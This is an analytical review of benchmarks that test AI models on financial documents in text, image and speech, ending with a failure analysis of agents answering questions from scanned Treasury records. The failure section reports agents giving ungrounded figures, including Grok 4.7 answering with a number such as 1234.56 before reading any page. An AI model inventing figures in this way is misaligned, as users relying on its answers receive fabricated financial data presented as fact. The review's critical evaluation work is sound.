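The full system beats the direct method by 31.9 points, but the direct method lacks page search as well as OCR text. Removing page search alone lowers the full system's score by 24 points, so the 31.9-point gap doesn't measure the value of OCR text as a substitute for images. The system uses OCR text mainly to find the right pages, which the VLM then reads as images.

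The losses from removing one stage at a time add up to about 43 points, more than the 31.9-point gap between the full system and the direct method. The stages depend on one another, since cleaner images improve the OCR and better OCR text improves the search, so no stage should be credited with a fixed number of points.

Document length probably explains most of the apparent disagreement. OCBC's financial statements typically run to more than 30 pages, with the relevant figure on one or two pages. On payslips of one to three pages, removing the search made almost no difference, and the direct method scored 88.7%. The models also differed, with SAP testing large commercial models and OCBC using open models that fit on a single graphics card. Some of OCBC's direct runs ran out of memory. OCBC's study also limited how many files a model could receive, so the direct method may not have had every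 page of the longest reports.

Neither study gave models checked text, so neither can separate reading errors from reasoning errors on its own. A better test would give the same model the right pages of a long report as images, as OCR text and as checked text. *OfficeQA Pro* does part of this by comparing raw with parsed documents, and other experiments give a model the same text as characters and as an image. Until someone runs the full test on financial statements, the two studies suggest that a strong VLM can often do without an OCR transcript of a short document, but needs some way to find the right page of a long one.

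### Whether more reasoning makes up for poor reading

If a model misreads a page, giving it more time to think may not help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 58% of which include an image. When the researchers sorted the wrong answers by cause, 73% were errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%.

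They also compared low reasoning effort with the highest setting. Their measure required a model to answer four related questions correctly four times each. The table shows the average gain across the 18 models.

| Type of question | Gain from more reasoning (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Arithmetic | 19.6 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Charts | 5.0 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

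Some types have only a few questions (arithmetic has 12), but the broader categories show the same pattern. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning raised the score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks, where there was still plenty of room to improve. Extended thinking also added little on ChartMuseum. Tools helped more there, but Kelly and colleagues didn't allow any.

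The researchers selected questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, and many involve tasks such as counting coffee mugs or naming the colours of letters in a neon sign, so the 73% is not an estimate for invoices or annual reports. The figure also depends on how many questions include an image. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned the causes of the errors, but a second judge from another company put the visual share at 72%.

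The benchmark provides another check on the assumption that errors are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 tries in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking the model again would rarely expose such an error, so getting the same answer twice is little evidence that the answer is right.

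## Comparing performance on text, images and speech

GPT-4o scores 40.9 on text, 55.5 on images and 55.6 on speech in MultiFinBen, the financial benchmark from Peng and colleagues. The higher speech score doesn't show that the model handles recordings of earnings calls, in which managers discuss a company's results, better than written material, because each modality has its own tasks. The text tasks include predicting whether a share price will rise, while one of the two speech tasks is only to transcribe what someone said.

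Calling a model better at text than at images may only mean that it scores higher on some text tests than on some image tests, a difference that depends on how hard those tests are. A company deciding whether to convert its scans or recordings into text needs to know whether the model answers the same questions better when the same content is given as text.

### One benchmark for three modalities

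Peng and colleagues combined text, images and speech in one benchmark, MultiFinBen, because analysts work with filings, tables, charts and earnings calls, while most financial benchmarks cover only text in one language. Older collections also contain many similar, easy tasks, which inflate the overall score. MultiFinBen therefore keeps at most one dataset for each combination of modality, language, task type and difficulty. If several qualify, it keeps the one on which the scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, an open text model, differ most.

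This leaves 34 datasets in five languages, 29 of which use text. Three use images. In two of these, models reproduce pages of English or Spanish documents as HTML, and the third has 450 questions about pictures of tables. The two speech datasets come from FinAudio, an earlier benchmark of financial recordings. In one, models transcribe short clips from earnings calls, and in the other they summarise whole calls. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reports results for 22 models.

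### What the averages do

The overall score is the mean of the text, image and speech averages. For GPT-4o, that is (40.91 + 55.54 + 55.56) / 3 = 50.67. A model scores zero for any modality the paper classes as unsupported.

| Model | Text | Images | Speech | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 33.0 | 25.0 | 48.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 38.8 | 16.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
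| Whisper-V3 | 0 | 0 | 51.6 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.2 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0 | 19.8 | 0 | 6.6 |

Whisper, a speech recogniser that can't answer a question about a balance sheet, ranks above Llama-3.1-70B, which has the best text score. This is because the two speech datasets together count as much as the 29 text datasets, so each speech dataset has 14.5 times the weight of a text dataset. If all 34 datasets counted equally, GPT-4o would come first with 43.1, Llama-3.1-70B second with 36.0, and Whisper would score 3.0.

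Leaving out the zeros for unsupported modalities doesn't help, because Whisper, a speech recogniser, would then average 51.6 and rank first in the study, ahead of GPT-4o.

The zeros are fair if a company must use one model for everything, but most companies can combine several. A combination of Llama-3.1-70B for text, LLaVA for images and Whisper for speech would score 37.9 and come second overall, ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni. It would probably do even better, because Llama could summarize Whisper's transcripts. Peng and colleagues take the low scores of single-modality models as evidence that financial work needs reasoning across modalities, but none of the 34 datasets requires a model to combine, say, a recording with a filing. A model can get a higher overall score by accepting more kinds of input, without reasoning across them.

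### What a zero can mean

A zero doesn't always mean that a model can't take the input. LLaVA has zero on every text dataset, most likely because nobody ran it on them. It got 59.3% on written questions about pictures of tables, so it can take text.

Qwen2.5-Omni has the highest score of any model on the table questions, 74.9%, but scores exactly 0.00 on both page transcription datasets. Together these have almost 22,000 pages, and their metric, ROUGE-1, gives credit for any word the output shares with the reference. A model that can read tables would surely get a few words right, so a failed run or empty output seems more likely than an inability to read the pages. The two zeros cut its image average from 74.9 to 25.0.

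GPT-4o also has a zero of this kind, on TAT-QA, a dataset of questions about tables and text in financial reports. Llama-3.1-70B scores 44.00 on it. Without TAT-QA, GPT-4o would lead on text by 42.4 to 42.1. The rule for choosing datasets makes such cases more likely because it gives priority to datasets on which these two models differ a lot, as they do when one of them fails for a technical reason.

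The zeros also make some tasks look harder than they are. Peng and colleagues report an average of 7.50% on PolyFiQA-Easy, a set of questions about financial statements and news in five languages. That average covers all 22 models, including the eight that have zeros on all text datasets because the paper classes them as vision or audio models. Those eight were probably never tested on the task, and their zeros lower the average by more than a third. The other 14 average 11.8%, so the task is still hard.

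### Why equal averages don't mean equal ability

GPT-4o's image and speech averages differ by only 0.02 points. They come from very different scores. (The paper's average implies the figure for table questions.)

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English pages to HTML | ROUGE-1 | 21.4 |
| Spanish pages to HTML | ROUGE-1 | 78.6 |
| Questions about pictures of tables | Accuracy | 66.7 |
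| Transcribing clips of earnings calls | Word error rate, converted | 97.9 |
| Summarising whole earnings calls | ROUGE-L | 13.2 |

The 97.9 is presumably 100 minus the word error rate, so GPT-4o got about one word in 50 wrong. The score doesn't show how many of those words were numbers. The clips average 14 seconds, while the calls in the summary task average 52 minutes. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares with the reference in the same order. The references are terse notes by experts, so a good summary in other words would score low, and a score of 13.2 doesn't mean the summary is 13% as good as the expert's. The paper has no scores for a second expert's summaries of the same calls, which would show what a good score is.

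The speech average of 55.6 does not reflect the model's performance on either task. Adding another transcription dataset with a similar score would have raised the average to about 70 without any change in the model.

The text scores have a similar problem. For fraud detection and share prices, the benchmark uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a model no better than chance. Several models score exactly 50.00 on these tasks, so the conversion to a 0–100 scale apparently turns a coefficient of zero into 50. On the table questions, 50 means half the answers were right. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't subtract the score expected from guessing and that this may overstate performance on some tasks.

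MultiFinBen comes close to comparing the same content as text and speech in one case. Its summary task uses recordings of 64 calls from ECTSum, whose written transcripts form one of the text datasets. GPT-4o scores 13.2 on the recordings and 0.00 on the transcripts, even though the transcripts are scored with ROUGE-1, which is more lenient because it ignores word order. Llama-3.1-70B also scores 0.00 on the transcripts. Something probably went wrong in running or grading the text version, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o summarises better from speech or from text.

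### References for the page images

The two page transcription datasets have weak references. For the English one, Peng and colleagues started from American company filings in HTML, rendered them as PDFs where no PDF existed, and split them into page images. To find the HTML that belonged to each page, a program ran OCR on the page and looked for the HTML with the most similar meaning, as measured by a language model. This method can match the wrong passage in company filings, where the balance sheets of a group and its parent company may differ in little except the figures. The program could also choose the right passage but start or end it in the wrong place, and a perfect transcription would then lose marks. Pages rendered from HTML are also much cleaner than real scans.

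The Spanish references come from an OCR program that read pages of Peruvian regulatory documents. The researchers wrapped the resulting text in HTML tags. If the program misread 4,980 as 4,960, a model that made the same mistake would score higher than one that read the figure correctly. The score measures agreement with the OCR program, so it is a poor test of whether a newer model reads better than OCR.

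GPT-4o scores 57 points lower on the English pages than on the Spanish ones, which would be surprising if the scores measured only reading. Llama-4-Scout instead scores higher in English (12.4) than in Spanish (4.1). Differences in the HTML tags, the references and the models' output formats could all contribute. Finding out how much of the gap is real would require correcting the references for a sample of pages in each language.

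The stated aim of both datasets is to recover headings, tables and layout as well as words, which ROUGE-1 can't test.

### The same words as text and as pictures

ReadBench avoids the problem of references by starting with text and converting it into images. Clavié and Brand (2025), in *TIL*, tested nine models on questions from popular text benchmarks, with and without this conversion. They turned the passages into images of A4 pages but left the instructions and questions as text. In exams with no passage, they converted the answer options instead.

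Almost all the models did worse with images than with text. On inputs of less than a page the loss was mostly small, though it tended to be larger on harder exams. On inputs of several pages, every model did much worse with images. Length alone can't explain this, since the text version was just as long. Some of the loss in ReadBench may come from handling many images at once rather than from poor reading, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in SynthDocBench nearly doubled when each image contained five pages.

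Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well on images at 72 and 300 pixels per inch, although a page at 72 looks blurry to a person. The test used ordinary type on a clean background, so the result may not hold for the small print under a balance sheet.

GPT-4o did only slightly worse with images than with text overall, and it did better with images on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Clavié and Brand suspect that the model's *text* performance on those questions had become unusually poor. A small gap between text and images can mean that a model does equally well or equally badly on both, so a report needs to give both scores as well as the difference.

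Clavié and Brand also checked whether the same questions caused trouble for different models. Over a third of the questions caused a loss for just one model, another 26% for two, and none for more than seven of the nine. They conclude that each model has its own reasons for failing. A simpler explanation may be that models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, since such random changes would also differ from model to model. Asking every question twice as text would show how many changes to expect without any images. The scores for single subsets are also rough, because each subset has only 35 questions and one answer is worth almost three points.

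### The same information in another notation

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, object to tests that merely turn text into pictures, because they think such tests mainly measure whether a model recognises symbols. (This team is not behind ChartMuseum or FinMMDocR.) For invoices and accounts, users want to know exactly that. The objection is stronger for charts. A bar chart contains the same information as its data table but shows it through lengths and positions, which a picture of the table doesn't do.

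SEAM compares notations that differ in this way. A chess position is shown as a board or as a line of letters and digits, and a molecule as a diagram or a formula string. Music is shown as a printed score or in a typed notation. A network is shown as dots joined by lines or as a grid of ones and zeros that records which dots are connected. Each of the 3,200 questions has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the newest model from each of the two main companies in the test.

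| Subject | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Networks | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |
| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 57.8 |

Of the 21 models, 18 did better with text than with images. The other three are small models with scores not far above guessing. Overall, GPT-5 scored 17 points higher with text and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 25 points higher, but these gaps depend heavily on the choice of subjects. GPT-5's gap would shrink to about 7 points without music, and Claude's to about 14 without networks. On chess alone, GPT-5 did slightly better with images.

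The text condition may introduce errors of its own. On networks, GPT-5 scored 79.1% with text and 68.4% with images, but 99.9% with both. Its two smaller versions scored 78.8% and 76.8% with text and at least 99% with both, even though the smallest is much weaker in chemistry and music. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.4% from the same text, so the text must have contained the necessary information. Perhaps the GPT-5 models all misunderstood something about the grid format that the image made clear. If so, the text scores understate what these models can do, and GPT-5's real gap between text and images is wider than 11 points.

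Language models also have to process text before they can use it, by splitting it into short pieces called tokens. Tang and colleagues found that the open models often split chemical and chess notation in places that make no sense. They tried splitting the chess notation more sensibly for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but its accuracy hardly changed (from 54.2% to 54.0%). The model had never trained on text split that way, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

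When given images of networks, models sometimes invented connections, especially where lines crossed near the edge of one of the patches a model divides a picture into. Line charts with crossing lines might cause similar errors. Image quality seems to matter less, because changing the resolution, removing colour or turning the pictures upside down changed accuracy by at most about three points.

### Whether the answers agree

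A model can have the same average score on two versions of a test while getting different questions right in each. SEAM therefore also measures how often a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question. GPT-5 does so 62.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 57.5%.

Some agreement happens by chance. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right from text and a share *b* right from images, and the two results have nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement on questions with four options is:

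chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / 3

The first part covers questions the model answers correctly both times, and the second covers those where it happens to choose the same wrong option. Tang and colleagues use a version that assumes equal accuracies and find that most models' agreement is closer to this baseline than to full agreement. With GPT-5's actual accuracies, chance agreement is 53%.

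They also point out that a model could in theory agree with itself almost perfectly even if its accuracy were low. That is only possible when its accuracy is similar on text and images. GPT-5's accuracy is 17 percentage points higher on text than on images, so at least 17% of its answers must differ, and its agreement can't exceed 83%. Its actual agreement of 62.7% is about a third of the way from chance to that maximum. Agreement above chance doesn't prove that the model reasons the same way about both forms, since it is likely to answer an easy question correctly in both.

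### Adding speech

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to speech and other sounds. It has 10,220 multiple-choice items, each in six versions, for a total of 61,320 questions. Each version has the question content in one modality and the answer options in another. For example, a model may see a picture of a dog and choose among four recordings, or hear a bark and choose among four written labels. To compare sound with images, the researchers keep the options as text and change only the content, or keep the content as text and change only the options.

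Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model, but its accuracy fell considerably when content came as audio instead of text. The best models reached around 70% on recognition and language tasks but scored 15 to 25 points lower on questions about space and time. Models also did better when the answer options were text than when they were pictures or sounds.

Text, audio and video versions of a test item may not be equally difficult, even when they are meant to have the same content. One task asks how many times a tennis player hits the ball. The video shows three hits and the recording contains three sounds, but the text reads "3 times", so whoever wrote it has already done the counting. Similarly, the label "dog barking" already identifies the sound. People would also find the text versions easier, so a gap between text and audio on such items doesn't by itself reveal a weakness in the model. Oracle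 text for an unlabelled chart has the same problem.

The language tasks are closer to document work. In one, the model must match a phrase across print, speech and text, and the wrong options differ by only a word or two. Another tests translation between English and Chinese, with wrong options that may change a number or a name. A speech synthesiser produced at least some of the recordings, which are probably easier to follow than a finance director's speech over a poor phone line.

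*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) lists several other studies, including one on complex documents, in which models changed their answers when given equivalent information in another form. So the effect is well established, but its current size is unclear because the newest models in ReadBench, SEAM and XModBench date from 2025, and models have become much better at reading charts since then. Kelly and colleagues recently found that most errors on their easy questions were visual, which suggests that images remain harder than text, though they didn't put the same questions in both forms.

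### Designing a fair comparison

Neither SEAM nor XModBench includes financial tables. A test of such tables could start with 200 questions about accounts like those of Harrow Mills. The model would answer each question twice, once from an HTML table and once from an image rendered from that HTML. The questions and answers would be text both times, and the same program would grade every answer.

Using the same questions in both formats makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 20 questions correctly only with the HTML and 8 only with the picture. The gap is 6 points, and if the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The researcher should also run the HTML version twice. If 15 answers change between right and wrong across those two runs, many of the 28 differences between HTML and picture may be due to variation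 between runs.

Speech tests need more planning because someone has to decide how to read a table aloud. The speaker could read the two dates first and then each row of figures, leaving the listener to remember which figure belongs to which year. Or the speaker could say "total current liabilities at the end of 2024, four thousand nine hundred and eighty", which links each number to its labels so the model doesn't have to. The fairest test therefore compares the model's performance on the recording with its performance on the speaker's script as text. Any difference between those two results comes from the speech, while comparing the script with the HTML table shows the effect of wording and layout.

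The scores need a baseline as well. For multiple-choice questions, a simple correction puts guessing at zero and a perfect score at 100%:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On the music questions in SEAM, GPT-5 scores 80.6% with text and 34.3% with images. Guessing would score 25%, and correcting for it lowers the scores to 74% and 12%, so GPT-5 can read very little printed music. Human scores for each form would also help to interpret such gaps. If accountants make twice as many mistakes after hearing a table as after seeing it, a model that does the same has no special weakness in speech.

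If a model can't take a type of input, the report should put a dash in that column and distinguish this from a failed run and from a test nobody ran. A text model paired with a separate speech recogniser can have its own row. For MultiFinBen, that row would show how well Llama-3.1-70B summarises an earnings call from Whisper's transcript, which is more useful to an analyst than Llama's zero for speech.

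## Failure analysis of agents searching scanned Treasury records

Most of the tests described so far gave the model the page it needed. An analyst with a shared drive full of scans has to find the page first, then choose among several similar figures. OfficeQA Pro, its successor, and TreasuryQA Bench test both steps on U.S. Treasury publications.

### Questions that earlier agents failed

OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about the Treasury Bulletin, which the Treasury published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The archive has 89,000 pages and over 26 million numbers. One question requires fitting a straight line to federal income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942 and giving the slope and intercept to three decimal places. According to *OfficeQA Pro*, 62% of the questions need analysis beyond basic arithmetic and 22% need an outside figure, such as an old exchange rate. Numerical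 answers must match exactly.

Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, which presented the first version of the benchmark in late 2025, says that the company removed the text layers because their OCR was inaccurate. An agent that relied on them would have repeated the OCR errors.

Databricks dropped questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. It then moved another 113 questions into an easier set because agents using those two models both got them right. The scores therefore measure how newer agents do on questions that at least one older agent failed. They would probably be higher on an ordinary set of analysts' questions.

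Without documents, none of the three newer models got more than 2.3% of the answers exactly right. With a 5% tolerance, they got 17% to 24% right, so grading this leniently would overstate how well they read documents. Web search raised the best exact-match score to 11.3%. This score doesn't reliably show how much of the information is available online, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached its output limit before answering about 80% of the questions.

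### The right pages and better text

Databricks ran each agent with the whole archive and with only the pages it needed. It also compared the original PDFs with text from its own parser. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Agent | Archive, PDFs | Archive, parsed text | Right pages, PDFs | Right pages, parsed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
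| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Average | 34.1 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 59.7 |

Giving agents the right pages raised their scores by an average of 17.5 points, and giving them parsed text raised scores by 12.5. Doing both raised scores by 25.6 points, less than the sum of the two gains, probably because parsed text also helps agents find the right pages.

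The 16.1% relative gain from parsing reported in the paper's abstract matches the average gain for agents that already had the right pages. For agents searching the whole archive, the same calculation gives 44%, so the abstract understates how much parsing helped with the full task.

About 40% of answers were still wrong even with the right pages and parsed text. The paper attributes most of these errors to rounding too early or using the wrong formula. Some must still be reading errors, because the parsed text contains misread numbers and leaves out charts.

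The agents relied on software tools to read the PDFs, and GPT-5.4 mostly ran OCR programs from the command line, so the PDF columns don't measure how well the models themselves read page images. The setup can also help one model and hurt another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.6% when it received the right PDF pages in a single request with web search, but only 39.1% as an agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 36.1% to 60.9%.

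Scores also varied with the parser. Using an agent that Databricks built for this task, three models averaged 50.4% on text from the company's own parser, 38.4% on text from Docling and 31.1% on text from unstructured.io.

### People and table formats

Three people who had helped write the questions also took a test of 30 questions, drawn at random from the easy and hard sets combined. No one was given a question they had written or reviewed. The table compares their average accuracy and time per question with those of the three agents.

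| | People | Agents, PDFs | Agents, parsed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole archive | 34.6%, 31 min | 50.0%, 15 min | 56.7%, 4 min |
| Right pages | 51.1%, 19 min | 71.1%, 5 min | 72.2%, 2 min |

The three human annotators had no trouble reading the pages. Their most common mistake was choosing a similar figure, such as total public debt securities instead of interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units and made typing errors, such as entering 0.8525 for 0.88525. The agents never made typing errors but often struggled to extract the numbers from the PDFs. The annotators' results are weak evidence of how professional analysts would perform, because there were only three annotators and analysts would know which debt figure to use.

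Databricks also tested whether agents do better with tables in HTML or Markdown. Markdown can't merge cells, so Databricks joined each column's headings into one, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". Seven of the 11 models scored higher with HTML, three scored higher with Markdown, and one scored the same with both. Databricks concludes that HTML is slightly better, but the average score was higher with Markdown (43.5%) than with HTML (43.1%). The format seems to matter little once every column keeps its full heading.

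Agents were less accurate when the search results lost their table headings. One search method split the documents into short passages, so the middle of a long table could be retrieved without its column names. Accuracy with this method was 27% lower, in relative terms, than with ordinary file search. Adding the document's date, page header and table title to each passage recovered much of the loss.

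### A second archive and a commercial interest

Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* (2026) moves the test to about 1,400 Treasury account books and reports from 1793 to 2024, which total about 120,000 pages. Each question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro. An AI pipeline generated the 90 questions, and people then reviewed them.

Standard agents averaged 26.0% across five models. Databricks' own agent, Genie, scored 24 points higher with the same models. The post also gives averages across four models, 37.5% for standard agents and 52.8% for Genie. Those four can't all be among the five, because the fifth model's score would have to be negative.

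Databricks sells both Genie and the parser it uses, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison also changes the agent and the parser at the same time. In the earlier paper, parsed text alone raised standard agents' scores by 12.5 points, so much of Genie's advantage could come from the parser. Running the standard agents on the same parsed text would separate the two effects. In a competition on the same questions, the winning academic team scored 63.3%, slightly above Genie's best result of 60%.

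### TreasuryQA Bench

TreasuryQA Bench (October 2026) gives agents the 1,435 PDFs from the V2 archive, which have no machine-readable text, but not the parsed version. Tambi and colleagues wrote 55 new questions and adapted 15 from V2, using AI agents to draft them. An agent searches a simulated Dropbox folder and sends the file it finds to Reducto, a commercial document reader. It then has to answer with one number within 30 minutes.

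Ten agents attempted each of the 70 questions three times. In the table, the scan quality columns show the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with the number of questions in brackets. Costs are in US dollars per attempt and exclude Reducto's charges.

| Model | All | Solved all three times | Clear (26) | Blurry (24) | Very blurry (20) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8 | 45.7 | 62 | 72 | 60 | 1.56 |
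| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0 | 45.7 | 55 | 74 | 50 | 2.45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4 | 38.6 | 73 | 50 | 25 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0 | 37.1 | 55 | 58 | 37 | 1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9 | 27.1 | 54 | 54 | 12 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1 | 17.1 | 40 | 49 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.6 | 18.6 | 40 | 33 | 5 | 2.55 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1 | 11.4 | 37 | 33 | 7 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1 | 4.3 | 21 | 28 | 3 | 3.55 |
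| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7 | 8.6 | 24 | 19 | 3 | 1.17 |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon is not statistically significant, but the two fail differently. When Argon gives a number, it is right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Opus. But Argon ran out of time in 58 of its 210 attempts. Argon might suit someone who can wait and would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

Every agent scored lower on very blurry scans than on clear ones, though Opus by only two points. Half of the agents did better on blurry scans than on clear ones, so the groups must differ in more than sharpness. None of the 11 questions that need a statistic or a choice over many years involves a very blurry scan, while three of the seven that ask for a single printed figure do. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on those 11 questions, which may explain part of its lead on clear scans. Comparing copies of the same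 pages with controlled damage avoids this problem. Still, the drop from blurry to very blurry scans is too large to ignore, since seven of the ten agents scored at most half as well on the very blurry ones.

Agents succeeded in 37% of attempts to read one printed figure and 42% of attempts to calculate multi-year statistics. For agents that can run code, arithmetic seems to be less of an obstacle than reading faint digits.

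### A faint 8 in 1945

One published question asks for the combined balance of the States and Territories in the unemployment trust fund, excluding the railroad account, on June 30, 1945. The answer, 6,679,29?,407.45, is in a row labelled "Subtotal" on page 668 of a 766-page volume. The question mark stands for the faint digit described earlier.

The same table settles whether the digit is a 6 or an 8. Subtracting withdrawals from receipts gives the balance:

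9,010,689,947.62 − 2,331,391,540.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

Subtracting the railroad account from the grand total gives the same figure:

7,315,691,196.62 − 636,392,789.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

The 51 separate State and Territory balances also add up to it.

Eleven of the 30 attempts gave the right figure, and 16 gave 6,679,296,407.45, which is $2,000 (0.00003%) too low. A 1% tolerance would allow an error of about $67 million in either direction and, according to Tambi and colleagues, would accept every wrong number that agents gave for this question. At least 27 attempts would then have passed, raising the success rate from 37% to at least 90%. The misread figure would score 0.94 on ANLS, the partial-credit score for short answers.

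The benchmark's grader is a Python program with a rounding tolerance of about a dollar on dollar amounts and a small fraction of a percent on other answers. The researchers also tried an LLM judge with the same answer keys. It accepted 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off. If the judge graded all 2,100 replies, those mistakes would raise the overall score by only 1.5 points, but the answers it wrongly accepted were near misses, which the benchmark is meant to catch.

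The scoring program gives the same zero to a wrong figure and to an honest "I can't read this". This is a weakness because an accountant would much prefer the second.

### Checking figures against totals

The totals check works on any table that includes enough of its own sums. If a model misread the total of 4,980 on the Harrow Mills balance sheet as 4,960, the check would show that its reading was 20 less than the sum of the three lines above.

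The gap could mean that the total is 20 too low or that one of the lines is 20 too high. The total is the most likely error here, because an 8 is easily misread as a 6, while misreading trade payables of 2,290 as 2,310 would take two wrong digits. If a table has totals for both rows and columns, one misread cell makes one row and one column fail to add up, and the error is where they cross.

Checking that figures add up to their total doesn't catch every error. If a model swaps the two year headings, both columns still add up. If it opens the parent company's balance sheet by mistake, those figures add up too. The check can also flag correct figures, because rounding may leave their sum off by one or two in the last digit.

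Sometimes the printed page is wrong. A Treasury volume lists the Census Bureau's net outlays for 1979 as $50,521,194.74, but the rows above the subtotal add up to $50,531,194.75. Agents had to calculate the percentage change to 1980, which is 9.11% using the correct subtotal and 9.13% using the printed one. Seventeen of the 30 attempts produced 9.11% and eight produced 9.13%.

Seven of the 70 questions depend on such a misprint. Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts on these questions and 41% on the rest. In 30 failed replies, the agent's check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 once worked out the correct total and then wrote, "My answer uses the printed figure." That choice is defensible if someone asks what figure a document shows, but Tambi and colleagues count it as wrong because their questions ask for the actual amount.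 Reporting both figures would serve a real user best, but the answer format allows only one.

### Why attempts failed

The ten agents failed 1,269 of their 2,100 attempts. About three-quarters of the failures ended in a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers differed from the correct one in a single digit. An AI agent assigned each failure one main cause from the following list, and a second check of a sample confirmed 93% of these assignments.

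| Cause | Stage | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread digit | Extraction | The agent used a wrong digit from the scan or from Reducto's text without checking it |
| Printed figure kept | Checking | The agent reported the printed figure although the table's totals pointed to another |
| Wrong source | Search | The figure came from the wrong volume, an outdated edition or outside the archive |
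| Wrong row | Selection | The agent found the right table but used the wrong line, column or period |
| Wrong method | Calculation | The inputs were right but the calculation or definition was wrong |
| Ungrounded | Invention | The figures appear in nothing the agent read |
| Gave up | No answer | The agent declined or said the archive lacked the data |
| Out of time | No answer | The time limit came before a final number |
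| Ended early | No answer | The attempt stopped for another reason before a final number |

Misread digits caused 36% of failures, more than any other problem, and were the most common cause for seven of the ten agents. The next most common causes were running out of time and keeping a printed figure. Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones.

The table assigns one cause to each failure, which hides how causes combine. For example, either reading the digits more accurately or checking the totals would have prevented the 1945 error. The first category also includes both cases where the agent misread the page image and cases where it copied a wrong digit from Reducto's output. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never looked at a page image, so nearly all of their wrong digits must have come from OCR text.

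Viewing the page image gave agents only a limited advantage. They succeeded in 42% of attempts in which they viewed an image and 29% of the others, but the difference was not significant among attempts lasting five minutes or more. On very blurry scans, Gemini 3.8 Flash viewed the page in nearly all its attempts but still misread more than half of the answers it gave.

In 36 attempts, Grok 4.7 instead gave a number, in one case 1234.56, before reading any page. This often followed a failed upload.

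Repeating a question or asking another agent would not have caught many of these errors. In 72 cases, an agent gave the same wrong number all three times it answered a question. For 62% of the wrong numbers, at least one other agent gave the same number. Agents solved 68 of the 70 questions at least once, but a majority vote would have solved at most 50. Agreement between these agents is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because all ten relied on Reducto to read the pages and one error in its text could mislead them all.

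### How far the results depend on the tools

Finding the right volume was easy in TreasuryQA Bench because the file names contain the year and the instructions explain them. Agents typically sent a volume to the reader within a minute. The search would be harder on a company drive where files have names like "scan_0047". In OfficeQA Pro, by comparison, providing the right pages raised scores by 17.5 points.

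Using the reader was harder. Claude Opus 5.5's first request for a page succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 15% for GLM 5.3 Flash. Reducto's instructions caused some of the trouble. One tool description listed an option that the server accepted only with an extra setting, and the server refused 1,317 requests as a result. A model that handles such faults badly scores low on this test even if it reads pages well.

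Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran in the same software but scored 23 points apart, so the tools were not the only source of the differences.

The software that parses the scans may also determine which mistakes appear. Before the main test, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent tried the 70 draft questions with text parsed by Databricks. On 39 of them, it gave a wrong answer that the researchers had listed or later added to their lists. In the main test, which used text parsed by Reducto, only 20 of the 303 listed wrong answers came up. Different OCR errors are a likely explanation, although the researchers also reworded some questions between the two tests.

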